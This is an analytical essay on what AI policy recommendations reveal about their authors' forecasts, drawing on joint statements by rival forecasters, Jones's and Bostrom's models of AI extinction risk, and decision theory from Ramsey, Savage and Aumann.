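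Narayanan and Kapoor had no date to revise. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that their view remains correct unless there is a sharp break with the past, perhaps through recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). He still expects organizations to take decades to adapt. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, again predicted that the speed of human and organizational change would limit AI's effects more than progress in capabilities would.

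Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their priorities more than their forecast. In 2025, they explained that they hadn't discussed recursive self-improvement much because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. A year later, Kapoor and colleagues were founding a research organization whose first research direction was measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement.

The two sides may now disagree more than they did when they signed. The *AI 2027* side had agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and a shift of a year and a half could easily have ended that agreement. But none of these changes gives either side a reason to drop a policy on the list, which is some evidence that the policies don't depend on a particular date.

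### Four ways to agree on a measure

A measure can be the best choice under every forecast. In the toy rule for pausing, C was the net harm a pause would do if no disaster was coming. For a precaution that would be useful even then, C is negative, so under the rule it is worth taking whatever the chance of disaster, p. Expertise in government is a plausible example, because officials who understand AI would be useful whether it transforms the world by 2030 or spreads gradually for 50 years. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing about someone's estimate of p from their support for it, though the support does suggest that they expect the government to use its expertise well, which a person who distrusts regulators might not.

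In other cases the measure has a downside, but everyone thinks the danger is likely enough to justify it. Suppose that watching for a secret intelligence explosion would avert a loss 49 times as large as the effort it would waste if none was coming. Watching is then worthwhile if the chance of an explosion is above 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%. Someone who puts the chance at 60% and someone who puts it at 5% would both support it. If they agree about the stakes, their support shows only that each puts the chance above 2%. If they don't, each has their own threshold, as Ana and Ben did.

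This may partly explain the joint statement. A note in the Asterisk statement quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as acknowledging that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if someone achieved recursive self-improvement. They can want warning of an explosion without expecting one. The person at 60% would support a more burdensome measure, such as a ban that was worthwhile only above 30%, but the person at 5% would not.

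People can also trade concessions. In the US Compromise of 1790, Virginians in Congress who had opposed a federal takeover of the states' war debts let it pass, and in return the national capital went to the Potomac, on Virginia's border. Their final votes did not mean they had come to like the takeover. Support given as part of a trade shows only that someone preferred the whole package to no deal. A reader can learn more from what each side asked for first. The joint statement shows no sign of such a trade, and its authors had little reason to make one, since they could leave out of their essay whatever they disagreed about.

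Finally, a recommendation can be worded loosely enough for people with rival forecasts to support it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended this ban against Dean Ball. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

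Two signatories' published comments show how differently people read what they signed. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist, wrote that it was a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it could cause human extinction, and not really a ban in the usual sense. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates people, preys on children and makes money from advertising, and thought this was what technology companies meant by superintelligence. A provably safe superintelligence used to sell advertisements would meet Russell's stated objection but not Gordon-Levitt's.

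The signatures therefore reveal little about when these people expect superintelligence, or even what they think it is. They do show that each person was willing to support a ban publicly, which rules out some combinations of beliefs and values. To find out whether the agreement goes further, one could ask the signatories about a specific bill that defines superintelligence.

The joint statement also contains loose wording. It calls for independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training but doesn't specify what should happen if an auditor finds a model dangerous. The two sides might well disagree about whether the government should then be able to stop the training.

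### Agreeing without a shared theory

In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called agreements of this general kind *incompletely theorized agreements*. People agree on what to do in a particular case, and perhaps on a modest principle that supports it, but leave the deeper reasons open. For example, judges with different theories of free speech can agree that the government may not punish a particular speaker. Sunstein thought silence about the theory was often good because it saves time and because the losing side loses only the case, not an argument about its most basic commitments.

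The philosopher John Rawls had described something similar, which he called an *overlapping consensus*. People with different religious and moral outlooks accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. A Catholic might endorse freedom of religion because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist might endorse it because the state shouldn't judge theology.

The main difference is that Rawls was concerned with agreement on general principles for a whole society, which leaves room for argument about cases, while Sunstein was most interested in agreement on cases among people who may still disagree about principles. Rawls also distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce that each side would break as soon as it became strong enough. He wanted people to support the principles on moral grounds, and to keep supporting them if the balance of power changed.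 A trade of concessions like the one in 1790 doesn't have to meet that standard.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. Some researchers focus on existing problems, such as biased algorithms, and others on more distant ones, such as AI that threatens the survival of society. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate on particular policies without settling which problems matter more. They thought this made most sense when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and the practical problem is urgent.

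One of their examples is disinformation produced with AI. Someone worried about the next election and someone worried about society's ability to handle advanced AI in 30 years both have a reason to protect public debate. Another is a norm that researchers should consider misuse before publishing. One supporter might worry about criminals using the research, and another about the long-term risks of developing advanced AI in the open.

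Stix and Maas also use history to argue that cooperation gives experts more influence. Scientists who worked together helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles, while nanotechnology researchers may have lost a chance to shape policy because of a public quarrel in 2003. This is fairly weak evidence, because they discuss only three cases and political influence has many causes. They are more convincing about the weaknesses of their own proposal. People who haven't examined their disagreement may not know when their agreement will break down. They may settle on one policy too early and never have the conversation that would have led them all to prefer another. They may also agree only on something too vague to commit anyone to anything, such as that developers should be "responsible".

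The joint statement avoids some of this because its authors wrote down where they disagree. We know, for example, that the agreement about critical systems could end if someone showed that an AI was reliably aligned. This makes the statement more informative than a typical incompletely theorized agreement, in which people don't state their reasons. It also suggests that people can discuss their theories openly and still cooperate, at least when they aren't trying to pass a law together.

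### Selecting measures to suit five futures

A single organization can look for measures that suit rival forecasts without negotiating with anyone. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did this in CFG's *AI Preparedness*, which recommends policies for Europe. It used five scenarios:

- **Plateau:** AI improves, but with diminishing returns.
- **Big AI:** progress continues at the current pace, and a few companies dominate.
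- **Arms Race:** the US and China compete, and safety comes second.
- **Diplomacy:** an accident, or strong evidence of danger, leads governments to cooperate, possibly on a pause.
- **Takeoff:** AI automates its own development and progress becomes very fast.

The evaluators began with more than 40 options. They rated each for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, and said how confident they were in recommending it. They also picked their ten favorites, and CFG kept 20 of the options.

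One of these recommendations would make it easier to invest across borders in the European Union by aligning member states' financial rules. CFG's reasons for it vary by scenario. CFG considers it critical in Big AI and Arms Race, because whoever can raise the most money has an advantage. In Takeoff, Europe would need to raise money quickly. In Diplomacy, money would give Europe something to offer in negotiations. In Plateau, it would help businesses adopt AI, though the need would be less urgent.

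By design, the list reveals very little about which future CFG expects. It reveals more about the evaluators' assumption that a richer and more capable Europe would be good in all five scenarios. The list includes building more European data centers and training European models. Someone who thinks that every additional competitor makes the race more dangerous could accept the same five scenarios and reject both measures, because they disagree about who should build AI rather than how fast it will progress.

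CFG's omissions are also hard to interpret, because it gave priority to measures that are politically achievable and not too specific to one scenario. The absence of a unilateral European pause, for example, could mean that the evaluators thought such a pause harmful, politically hopeless, or useful in only one or two futures.

### When a robust measure is only a minimum

Critics may object that this approach discards the measures that matter most to people who expect a catastrophe. The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose measure A is worth 2 in each of CFG's five scenarios, while measure B is worth 30 in Takeoff and −1 in each of the other four. Someone looking for robust measures would pick A. But if p is now the chance of Takeoff, the expected value of B is 30p − (1 − p), which is greater than 2 whenever p is above about 10%. To someone who thinks Takeoff is as likely as not, B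 is worth 14.5, about seven times as much as A.

As long as A doesn't get in the way of B, that person will still want both, and will gladly sign a statement that recommends only A. A reader can infer from the signature that they think A is worth having, but not that they think it is enough.

*AI 2027* shares three authors with *AI 2040*, which they published with three colleagues eight months after signing the joint statement. Nobody could have inferred from the policies they signed that November that they would recommend delaying superintelligence by ten years. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and China had not intervened. The joint statement asks developers to report on their safety measures, whereas *AI 2040* would require the data centers that train the most advanced models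 to publish their training methods and model designs. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen called the current course a "really scary status quo", and Kokotajlo said that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want more than the statement contains, but they want different things. Kapoor and colleagues want to make resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, central to managing AI risks. They think slowing AI down can provide valuable time, but criticize those who treat it as the main way to keep society safe. The original essay went further and argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Some signatories of the joint statement would therefore probably oppose *AI 2040* if someone proposed it as the next step.

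Whether a minimum is worth agreeing on depends on how it affects the chances of stronger measures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the "easy" measures will be very hard to achieve, and that if they fail there is little hope for the radical ones. Some of the easy measures would also make the radical ones more feasible, since a government with technical staff and access to audits is better able to notice an intelligence explosion and enforce a halt. But legislators who have just passed a transparency law may feel that they have dealt with AI and move on. Someone who expects strong AGI in 2030 can't wait long for a second law, so this risk matters more to the *AI 2027* team than to Narayanan and Kapoor. The team signed anyway, which suggests that they didn't expect the easy measures to crowd out the radical ones.

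People with rival forecasts can also agree in opposing stronger measures. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but concludes that their policies may be right. It argues that because AI is not normal, the US must not slow its defenses while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

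## The same forecasts with opposed plans

Ana and Mia agreed about the chance of disaster but made opposite recommendations because they disagreed about the stakes. Real pairs like them are hard to find, since people who publish plans seldom publish all their forecasts. Economists can instead construct such a pair with a model in which everyone has the same forecasts and only what they value differs.

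### How long to use a dangerous technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes people much richer but might kill them all. Each year of use raises their consumption by 10%, about five times as fast as the US economy has grown over the past 150 years, and carries a fixed risk of human extinction. The only decision is how many years to use it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that any survivors then keep the same standard of living forever.

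The answer depends on how much good the extra consumption does. Jones represents this with a parameter, γ (gamma), and the larger it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. Whenever γ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise well-being above a fixed ceiling.

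Let g be the growth rate, δ the annual risk, and c consumption as a multiple of today's. After T years of use, c is e^(gT) and the chance that people are still alive is e^(−δT). Jones counts being dead as zero, so expected utility is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c).

Here u(c) is the well-being people get from consuming c. It equals a constant plus log c if γ is 1, and a constant plus c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) otherwise. The constant sets how much better it is to be alive than dead.

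Using the AI for slightly longer exposes people to the risk, δ, of losing u(c). It also raises their consumption at a rate of g × c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the slope of u at that point. They should therefore continue as long as

δ × u(c) < g × c × u′(c).

Rearranging this gives the stopping rule, which is to continue until

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the US at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000 a year, so the value today is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and further growth benefits them less.

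With growth g of 10% and an annual risk δ of 1%, g/δ is 10, so people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ.

| γ | Value of a year of life | Consumption when it reaches 10 | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

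When γ is 1, the logarithm of consumption has to rise by 4, which takes 40 years at 10% growth a year. When γ is 2, consumption only has to rise by 57%.

The people in this table agree about how fast AI will make them richer, how likely it is to kill them, and what a year of life is worth today. But one of them would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, and another would shut the AI down in its third year.

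At an annual risk of 2%, they would all refuse to start. g/δ is then 5, and a year of life is already worth more than that. The same is true of any annual risk above about 1.67%, which is 10% divided by 6. So if an author accepted Jones's other numbers and recommended never starting, a reader could infer something about their forecast but nothing about γ. (Jones made up the figures of 1% and 2% for illustration, and says that our uncertainty surely includes both.)

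### Working backwards from the length of a plan

Suppose instead that an author recommends using the AI for 4.5 years. Their γ might be 2 and their estimate of the annual risk 1%, but other pairs of values also solve Jones's equation. If γ is 1, 4.5 years of growth raises the value of a year of life from 6 to about 6.45. That is the right time to stop if g/δ is also 6.45, which makes the annual risk about 1.55%. The same calculation for a γ of 3 gives an annual risk of about 0.64%.

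| γ | Annual risk | Years of use | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55% | 4.5 | 7% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.64% | 4.5 | 3% |

A reader can't distinguish these people by the length of the plan, because one of them thinks AI is more than twice as dangerous as another does but also benefits more from being rich. If they published the total risk, the reader could tell them apart.

### Why some readers object to calling γ risk aversion

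Economists call γ the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and for bets on money the name makes sense. Suppose someone is offered a coin flip that will either double or halve their consumption. If their γ is 1, they think the flip is exactly as good as keeping what they have. If their γ is 2, they think the flip is only as good as 80% of their current consumption for certain.

Some readers of Jones's paper objected to the name, because people's reluctance to gamble may not come only from the declining value of extra money. Buchak's cautious job-seeker, who gave less weight to unlikely gains, would turn down some bets even if every extra dollar were worth as much as the last. γ doesn't measure this kind of caution. Everyone in Jones's model weights outcomes by their actual probabilities, and the person whose γ is 3 stops early because more consumption would do them little good.

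Buchak's kind of caution can reverse a plan. Suppose someone has a γ of 1 and accepts that the annual risk is 1%, but squares the probability of survival, as the job-seeker would. The chance of surviving T years, e^(−0.01T), then counts as e^(−0.02T), just as if the annual risk were 2%. This person would refuse to start the AI, while someone with the same γ and forecast who didn't square the probability would use it for 40 years. An observer who saw only choices about how long to use the AI couldn't tell the cautious person from someone who really thought the annual risk was 2%.

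Whether γ is above 1 matters a great deal. If AI delivered infinite consumption immediately, someone whose γ was 1 or less would accept any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. Someone whose γ was 3 would accept a risk of at most 2.6%. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also find that a planner acting for humanity might choose not to develop AI that could do all valuable work, if some risk of extinction was unavoidable. In their model, only well-being without a ceiling can reverse this result, and even then the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk.

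### When AI could also lengthen lives

AI might extend people's lives as well as making them richer. In a second model, Jones lets people either adopt AI permanently or never adopt it, and they face the whole risk of extinction when they adopt it. The table shows the highest risk they would accept.

| γ | Consumption grows by 10% a year | Lifespans also double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
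| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If all three people agreed that the risk was 10% and that AI wouldn't affect lifespans, the person with a γ of 1.01 would adopt AI and the other two would refuse, purely because their values differ. But if they all expected AI to double lifespans from 100 years to 200, they would all adopt it. Extra consumption does people little good once they are near the ceiling on well-being, whereas a longer life is the same kind of benefit as not dying in a catastrophe.

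The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this idea much further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today is going to die of something. In his simplest calculation, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, they live another 40 years on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. That implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at launch, launching it raises life expectancy when

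(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97%.

This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

People could also wait for AI to become safer. Bostrom models this in several ways, and a simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose that launching now has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Meanwhile, about 1 person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. If the risk has fallen to P, waiting another year raises the chance of a successful launch by 0.05 × P, but costs 2.5% of people their 1 − P chance of a very long life. Waiting is worthwhile while

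0.05 × P > 0.025 × (1 − P),

that is, while P is above about a third. It would take about eight years to get there. People would then launch superintelligence despite a one-in-three chance that it would kill them all.

For many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom finds it best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Researchers would make the fastest progress on safety once they had the actual system to study. Many people who want a pause now would think this one came far too late.

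### Whether future generations count

These calculations include only people who are already alive. Someone who also counted future generations could accept every forecast in the example and want to wait much longer. They would regret the deaths during the delay, but extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Reducing the risk to 1% would take about 76 years. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, in which he thought that, from this perspective, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

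In *Full speed ahead!*, a critical response, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds no sign that Bostrom has stopped worrying about extinction. We also can't infer that Bostrom now cares only about living people, because he adopts their perspective for the analysis and leaves the other one for future work. Replying to critics online, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that this perspective was the correct one. He also writes in the paper that the results don't imply any particular policy by themselves.

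Counting future generations doesn't always make people more cautious. Suppose the same number of people are born every year and AI would double their lifespans, so that the population eventually doubles too. Jones shows that someone who added up everyone's well-being, now and in the future, would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction in exchange. This seems to be the opposite of Bostrom's earlier result because the person in Jones's example has to take the gamble now or give up longer lives forever. If they could wait for a safer AI, future generations could have the longer lives without such a high risk of extinction.

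Governments have good reasons to spend money to reduce existential risk from AI even if they ignore future generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that an American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the cases he considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the danger from AI. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think governments shouldn't rely on the argument from future generations, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. A large safety budget is therefore poor evidence that a government is thinking about the distant future.

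People may also share forecasts and values but have different things to lose. In the simplified version of Bostrom's model, someone who expected to live another five years would launch immediately at a 50% risk, because they'd have about a 20% chance of dying in each year of waiting. Someone who expected to live another 60 years would wait until the risk fell to about 25%, which would take roughly 14 years. Bostrom points out that they might not ask for these launch times, since an old person may want to wait for the sake of a grandchild.

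Consumption has a similar effect. In Jones's first model, an average American with a γ of 2 would refuse to start an AI with an annual risk of 2%. Someone with the same γ but half the consumption would value a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would want to use the AI for more than five years.

### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström objects that Bostrom can disown the conclusions by saying he was only exploring one perspective. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, when there may be no time to publish the other. This criticizes Bostrom's priorities and doesn't show that his arithmetic is wrong.

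Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. He expects that the average person, if asked what chance of being killed by AI they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey, but it seems likely that many people care about things other than how long and how well they live, including whether humanity continues. If so, even a policy that served only people alive today would have to give some weight to future generations.

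His other objection is that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Someone could share all of Bostrom's assumptions, and personally want to take the gamble, but still oppose a launch that most people hadn't agreed to. Their opposition would come from a view about legitimacy, and a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that they think the danger is high.

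Another critic pointed out that in Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Either way, average life expectancy is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly better than 40. Hardly anyone would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. But if we care even a little about future generations, a 97% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 97%, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

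Bostrom replied that the model shows when life expectancy would rise, not what level of risk is acceptable. He also said that killing people chosen by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the consequences were equally good, and that some people would object to the unequal lives that resulted. These replies are reasonable, but they are also reasons not to base a plan on life expectancy alone. Jones's models share the assumption that the critic attacked. Jones acknowledges that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that this could justify more caution.

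### Duties to citizens and duties to everyone

People also disagree about whether their own country's citizens should come first. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026), a RAND paper, applies the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everyone and reasons that depend on who you are. Anyone has a reason to reduce suffering, for instance, because suffering is bad, while a parent has a particular reason to look after their own child. National leaders have both kinds of reason, since they have a special duty to protect their own citizens, and powerful AI also gives them a duty to prevent grave harm to people anywhere.

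Cibralic argues that leaders should first rule out strategies that carry too much risk of an irreversible catastrophe, and only then favor their own citizens, rather than simply balance the two duties. This could lead to a third plan. Suppose, for example, that three American leaders agree on the following forecasts, in which the benefits already account for the chance of catastrophe.

| Strategy | Benefit to Americans | Benefit to everyone else | Chance of catastrophe |
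|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 | −4 | 5% |
| Keep a modest lead | 6 | −2 | 1% |
| Joint slowdown | 3 | 12 | 1% |

A leader who counted only Americans would race, while one who counted everyone equally would choose the joint slowdown, which has a total benefit of 15. A leader who followed Cibralic's approach and wouldn't tolerate a chance of catastrophe above 2% would rule out the race, then choose the modest lead because it is better for Americans.

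The third leader would switch to the race if its chance of catastrophe fell to 1%, but not if it only became more profitable. This distinguishes them from someone who rejects the race because its benefits are too small.

The approach is harder to apply if a rival will race regardless of what the US does. Every strategy might then carry a chance of catastrophe above the limit, and the leader would have to raise the limit or find some other way to choose. The supporters and opponents of export controls disagreed mainly about how China would respond, but they could also disagree about how much harm to people in China is acceptable for the sake of American security. Their recommendations alone wouldn't show which disagreement they had.

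### Whether real opponents ever share their beliefs

These examples assume that people agree about the facts, but a skeptic could reply that real opponents never do. If two people disagree about whether to pause, they probably also disagree about how dangerous AI is, how fast safety research will progress or what other countries will do. On this view, it is usually right to infer different beliefs from different plans.

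The models do show that people can favor opposed plans without holding different beliefs. Jones changed only γ, so γ alone explains why one person would use the AI for 40 years and another for 2.4. But the models don't show that values explain any actual dispute, and the skeptic is at least partly right about real opponents.

In an essay published early in 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described many ways AI could go terribly wrong but still argued for pressing ahead. Häggström found this position abhorrent. The two men probably had different forecasts as well as different attitudes to risk. Amodei said he was skeptical of theoretical arguments that AI will seek power and destroy humanity, because AI's behavior is so hard to predict from first principles. Häggström takes those arguments much more seriously.

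Häggström's dispute with Bostrom is more likely to be about values, since he mainly objects to whose interests Bostrom counts and who gets to decide. But they may disagree about facts too. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as developers moving to less cooperative countries or governments secretly cheating on an agreement. Häggström doesn't discuss that list in his response, so it's hard to know how much of it he accepts.

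The case for a pause in AI development can depend as much on whether others would continue as on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose two advisers both say there is a 20% chance of disaster if their country builds superintelligence, and both would give up its benefits to reduce that chance by 10 percentage points. The first thinks nobody else would build it, so a pause would remove the whole 20%. The second thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival would build it instead, with the same risk, so a pause would reduce the chance of disaster by only 2 percentage points, to 18%. Only the first would recommend a pause, although they have the same values and the same estimate of the danger.

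Beliefs about safety research can have the same effect. In the simplified version of Bostrom's model, people facing a 50% risk would wait about eight years to launch, until the risk fell to one in three, if they expected safety research to remove 5% of the remaining risk each year. If they expected it to remove only 1% a year, they would launch immediately, because too many people would die while they waited for a small improvement.

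The skeptic is right that people who agree on the danger can still hold very different beliefs, but this makes it harder to work out what someone believes from their plan. Suppose two people both put the risk of extinction at 15%, and one wants to adopt AI while the other refuses. They might have different values of γ, or they might both have a γ of 2 and expect different benefits from AI. In the second case, Jones's second model would lead one to refuse AI because they expected it only to make people richer, and the other to adopt it because they expected it to double lifespans too. A reader who thought the person adopting AI was more reckless would be wrong, because the two would differ in their forecasts about medicine and not in their attitudes to risk.

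## What choices can reveal about beliefs

Since the 1920s, philosophers and economists have tried to measure people's beliefs by watching how they bet. Bets are far better evidence of beliefs than plans are, because an experimenter can offer as many bets as they like, vary the stakes and pay out real money. If even a complete record of someone's bets isn't enough to determine what they believe, their recommendations alone can't be enough either.

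### Reading probabilities from bets

If someone would pay at most $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, their probability of rain is 30%, according to a proposal that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made in work published in the 1930s. *On rereading Savage* (2021) credits them with a theorem that a person's bets are coherent if and only if the resulting numbers obey the rules of probability. Someone with incoherent bets can lose money whatever happens. If the same person would also pay $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry, a bookmaker could sell them both tickets for $110 and would owe only $100.

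This simple version treats every dollar as equally valuable, so it gives wrong results for people who are cautious about money. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption. He considered choices between *acts*, each of which gives some outcome in every possible state of the world. If someone would rather get a prize if it rains than if the local football team wins, Savage inferred that they think rain is more likely. He also listed postulates that he thought a rational person's choices should meet. Anyone who meets them all chooses as if they were maximizing expected utility, and Savage's method assigns them exactly one set of probabilities.

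The method assumes that a prize is worth the same to the person whichever outcome occurs, which economists call state-independent utility. This is reasonable for a small bet on tomorrow's weather, but not for every bet. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an expert on a foreign country's politics who believes a certain candidate will win the election, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no amount of money would matter to her afterwards. She therefore bets against him, and anyone who took her bets as a forecast would expect him to lose.

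Bets on AI disasters have the same defect. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone would still pay nothing for a ticket that pays $100 if it does, because they wouldn't be there to collect. Savage's method would therefore put their probability of extinction at zero.

It may also be impossible to settle the bet. Marschak (1974) pointed out that nobody can pay off a bet on a hypothesis, because a hypothesis is not an observable event. In the toy rule for pausing, p was the chance that proceeding would end in disaster, and if governments pause, nobody will find out whether it would have.

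### The identification problem

Even if every bet could be settled, a person's choices would fit many different beliefs. Let p(s) be the probability that someone gives to a state s, and let u(s, x) be the value to them of getting outcome x in that state. They choose the option with the highest value of

Σ p(s) × u(s, x),

where Σ means adding up over all the states, and x is whatever the option gives them in each one.

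Now pick any positive number k(s) for each state. Multiply each probability by its k(s), then divide by the total, K, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Divide the utilities by the same k(s). The new probabilities and utilities are

q(s) = k(s) × p(s) / K and v(s, x) = u(s, x) / k(s).

Multiplying q(s) by v(s, x) cancels k(s) and leaves p(s) × u(s, x) / K. Each option's total is therefore its old total divided by K. Since K is the same for every option, the order of the options doesn't change. A person with beliefs p and utilities u would make the same choices as one with beliefs q and utilities v.

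Savage's postulates don't remove this problem. If someone's choices satisfy them, we can describe those choices using utilities that are the same in every state, and Savage's method gives the probabilities that go with that description. But other descriptions, with different probabilities and utilities that vary by state, fit the choices just as well. Baccelli (2021) observes in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could even assign the same probabilities to everyone who obeys the postulates and attribute all differences in their behavior to their utilities.

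Choices show how a person ranks the outcomes within a state and how willing they are to gamble on them. If someone's choices depend on what they would get in a state, they must think that state has some chance of occurring, but their choices don't show whether that chance is 1% or 99%.

### Why more choices don't separate Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben, the two imaginary authors who both recommend a pause, illustrate this. In the dangerous state, disaster is coming unless someone pauses AI, and in the safe state it isn't. Ana gives the dangerous state a probability of 10% and the safe state 90%. For her, a pause would avert a loss of 18 in the dangerous state and forgo a benefit of 1 in the safe one.

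If k is 5 for the dangerous state and 5/9 for the safe one, Ana's probabilities both become 50%. The loss becomes 18 / 5, or 3.6, and the benefit becomes 1 / (5/9), or 1.8. The probability of disaster is now one half and the loss is twice the benefit, which are Ben's beliefs and values.

It follows that asking Ana and Ben about other measures won't help. Suppose a partial pause would avert a fraction a of the loss if disaster was coming, and forgo a fraction b of the benefit if it wasn't. Ana supports it if

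0.1 × 18 × a > 0.9 × 1 × b,

and Ben supports it if

0.5 × 2 × a > 0.5 × 1 × b.

Both conditions simplify to 2a > b. Ana and Ben would both accept a measure that averts 30% of the loss and forgoes half the benefit, but reject one that averts only 20% of the loss and also forgoes half the benefit.

Ana and Ben may even change their minds together. Suppose researchers run a test and get a reassuring result, and both agree that this result was three times as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't. Ana's probability of disaster falls from 10% to about 3.6%, and Ben's falls from 50% to 25%. Each now puts the risk below their own threshold for pausing, so both recommend proceeding. The critic's paper discussed earlier changed only Ben's mind because it gave them both a figure of 10%, which Ana already held.

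Mia, who wants to proceed, could also make the same choices if she agreed with Ben that the chance of disaster is 50% but thought disaster was only 5/9 as bad as delay. So opposite recommendations don't prove that people have different forecasts, even if we know every choice of this kind that they would make.

Seeing more of a person's choices can help reveal their beliefs if we already know something about their values. Jones's model included people who would all use a dangerous AI for 4.5 years, but for different reasons. They would make different choices if the AI offered faster growth, because Jones fixed how much a year of life was worth to each of them today. We have no similar assumption about how bad Ana and Ben think a disaster would be.

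### The letters between Aumann and Savage

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem with Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), which the economist Jacques Drèze published. In the example that decision theorists took from their correspondence, a man usually called Mr. Smith has a gravely ill wife who needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. An observer tries to infer from Mr. Smith's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive.

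Baccelli considers several ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death. Suppose he thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, and that he would enjoy each dollar only half as much without her. A prize is then worth twice as much to him if she lives, so Savage's method puts his probability of her survival at two-thirds. If he wouldn't care about money at all after her death, the method puts that probability at 1. In both cases his choices obey all of Savage's postulates, so the observer has no sign of the mistake.

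If her death would make Mr. Smith more cautious, the observer would see his preference between two bets change with the size of the prize. Suppose he thinks she has a 50% chance of dying, and money is worth its face value to him if she lives but only the square root of that if she dies. He can bet either that she dies or that she lives and some other event also happens, a combination he thinks has a 10% chance. With a $100 prize, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10, or 5, to him and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100, or 10, so he prefers the other bet. With a $9 prize, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, and the other is worth 0.1 × 9, or 0.9, so he prefers to bet on her death. He can't think that each outcome is more likely than the other, so the observer knows that the prizes affected his choices but still doesn't know what he believes.

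Savage replied that such examples describe the outcomes badly. Mr. Smith is choosing between outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has failed", not just between sums of money. If outcomes include everything he cares about, each can have the same value to him whatever happens.

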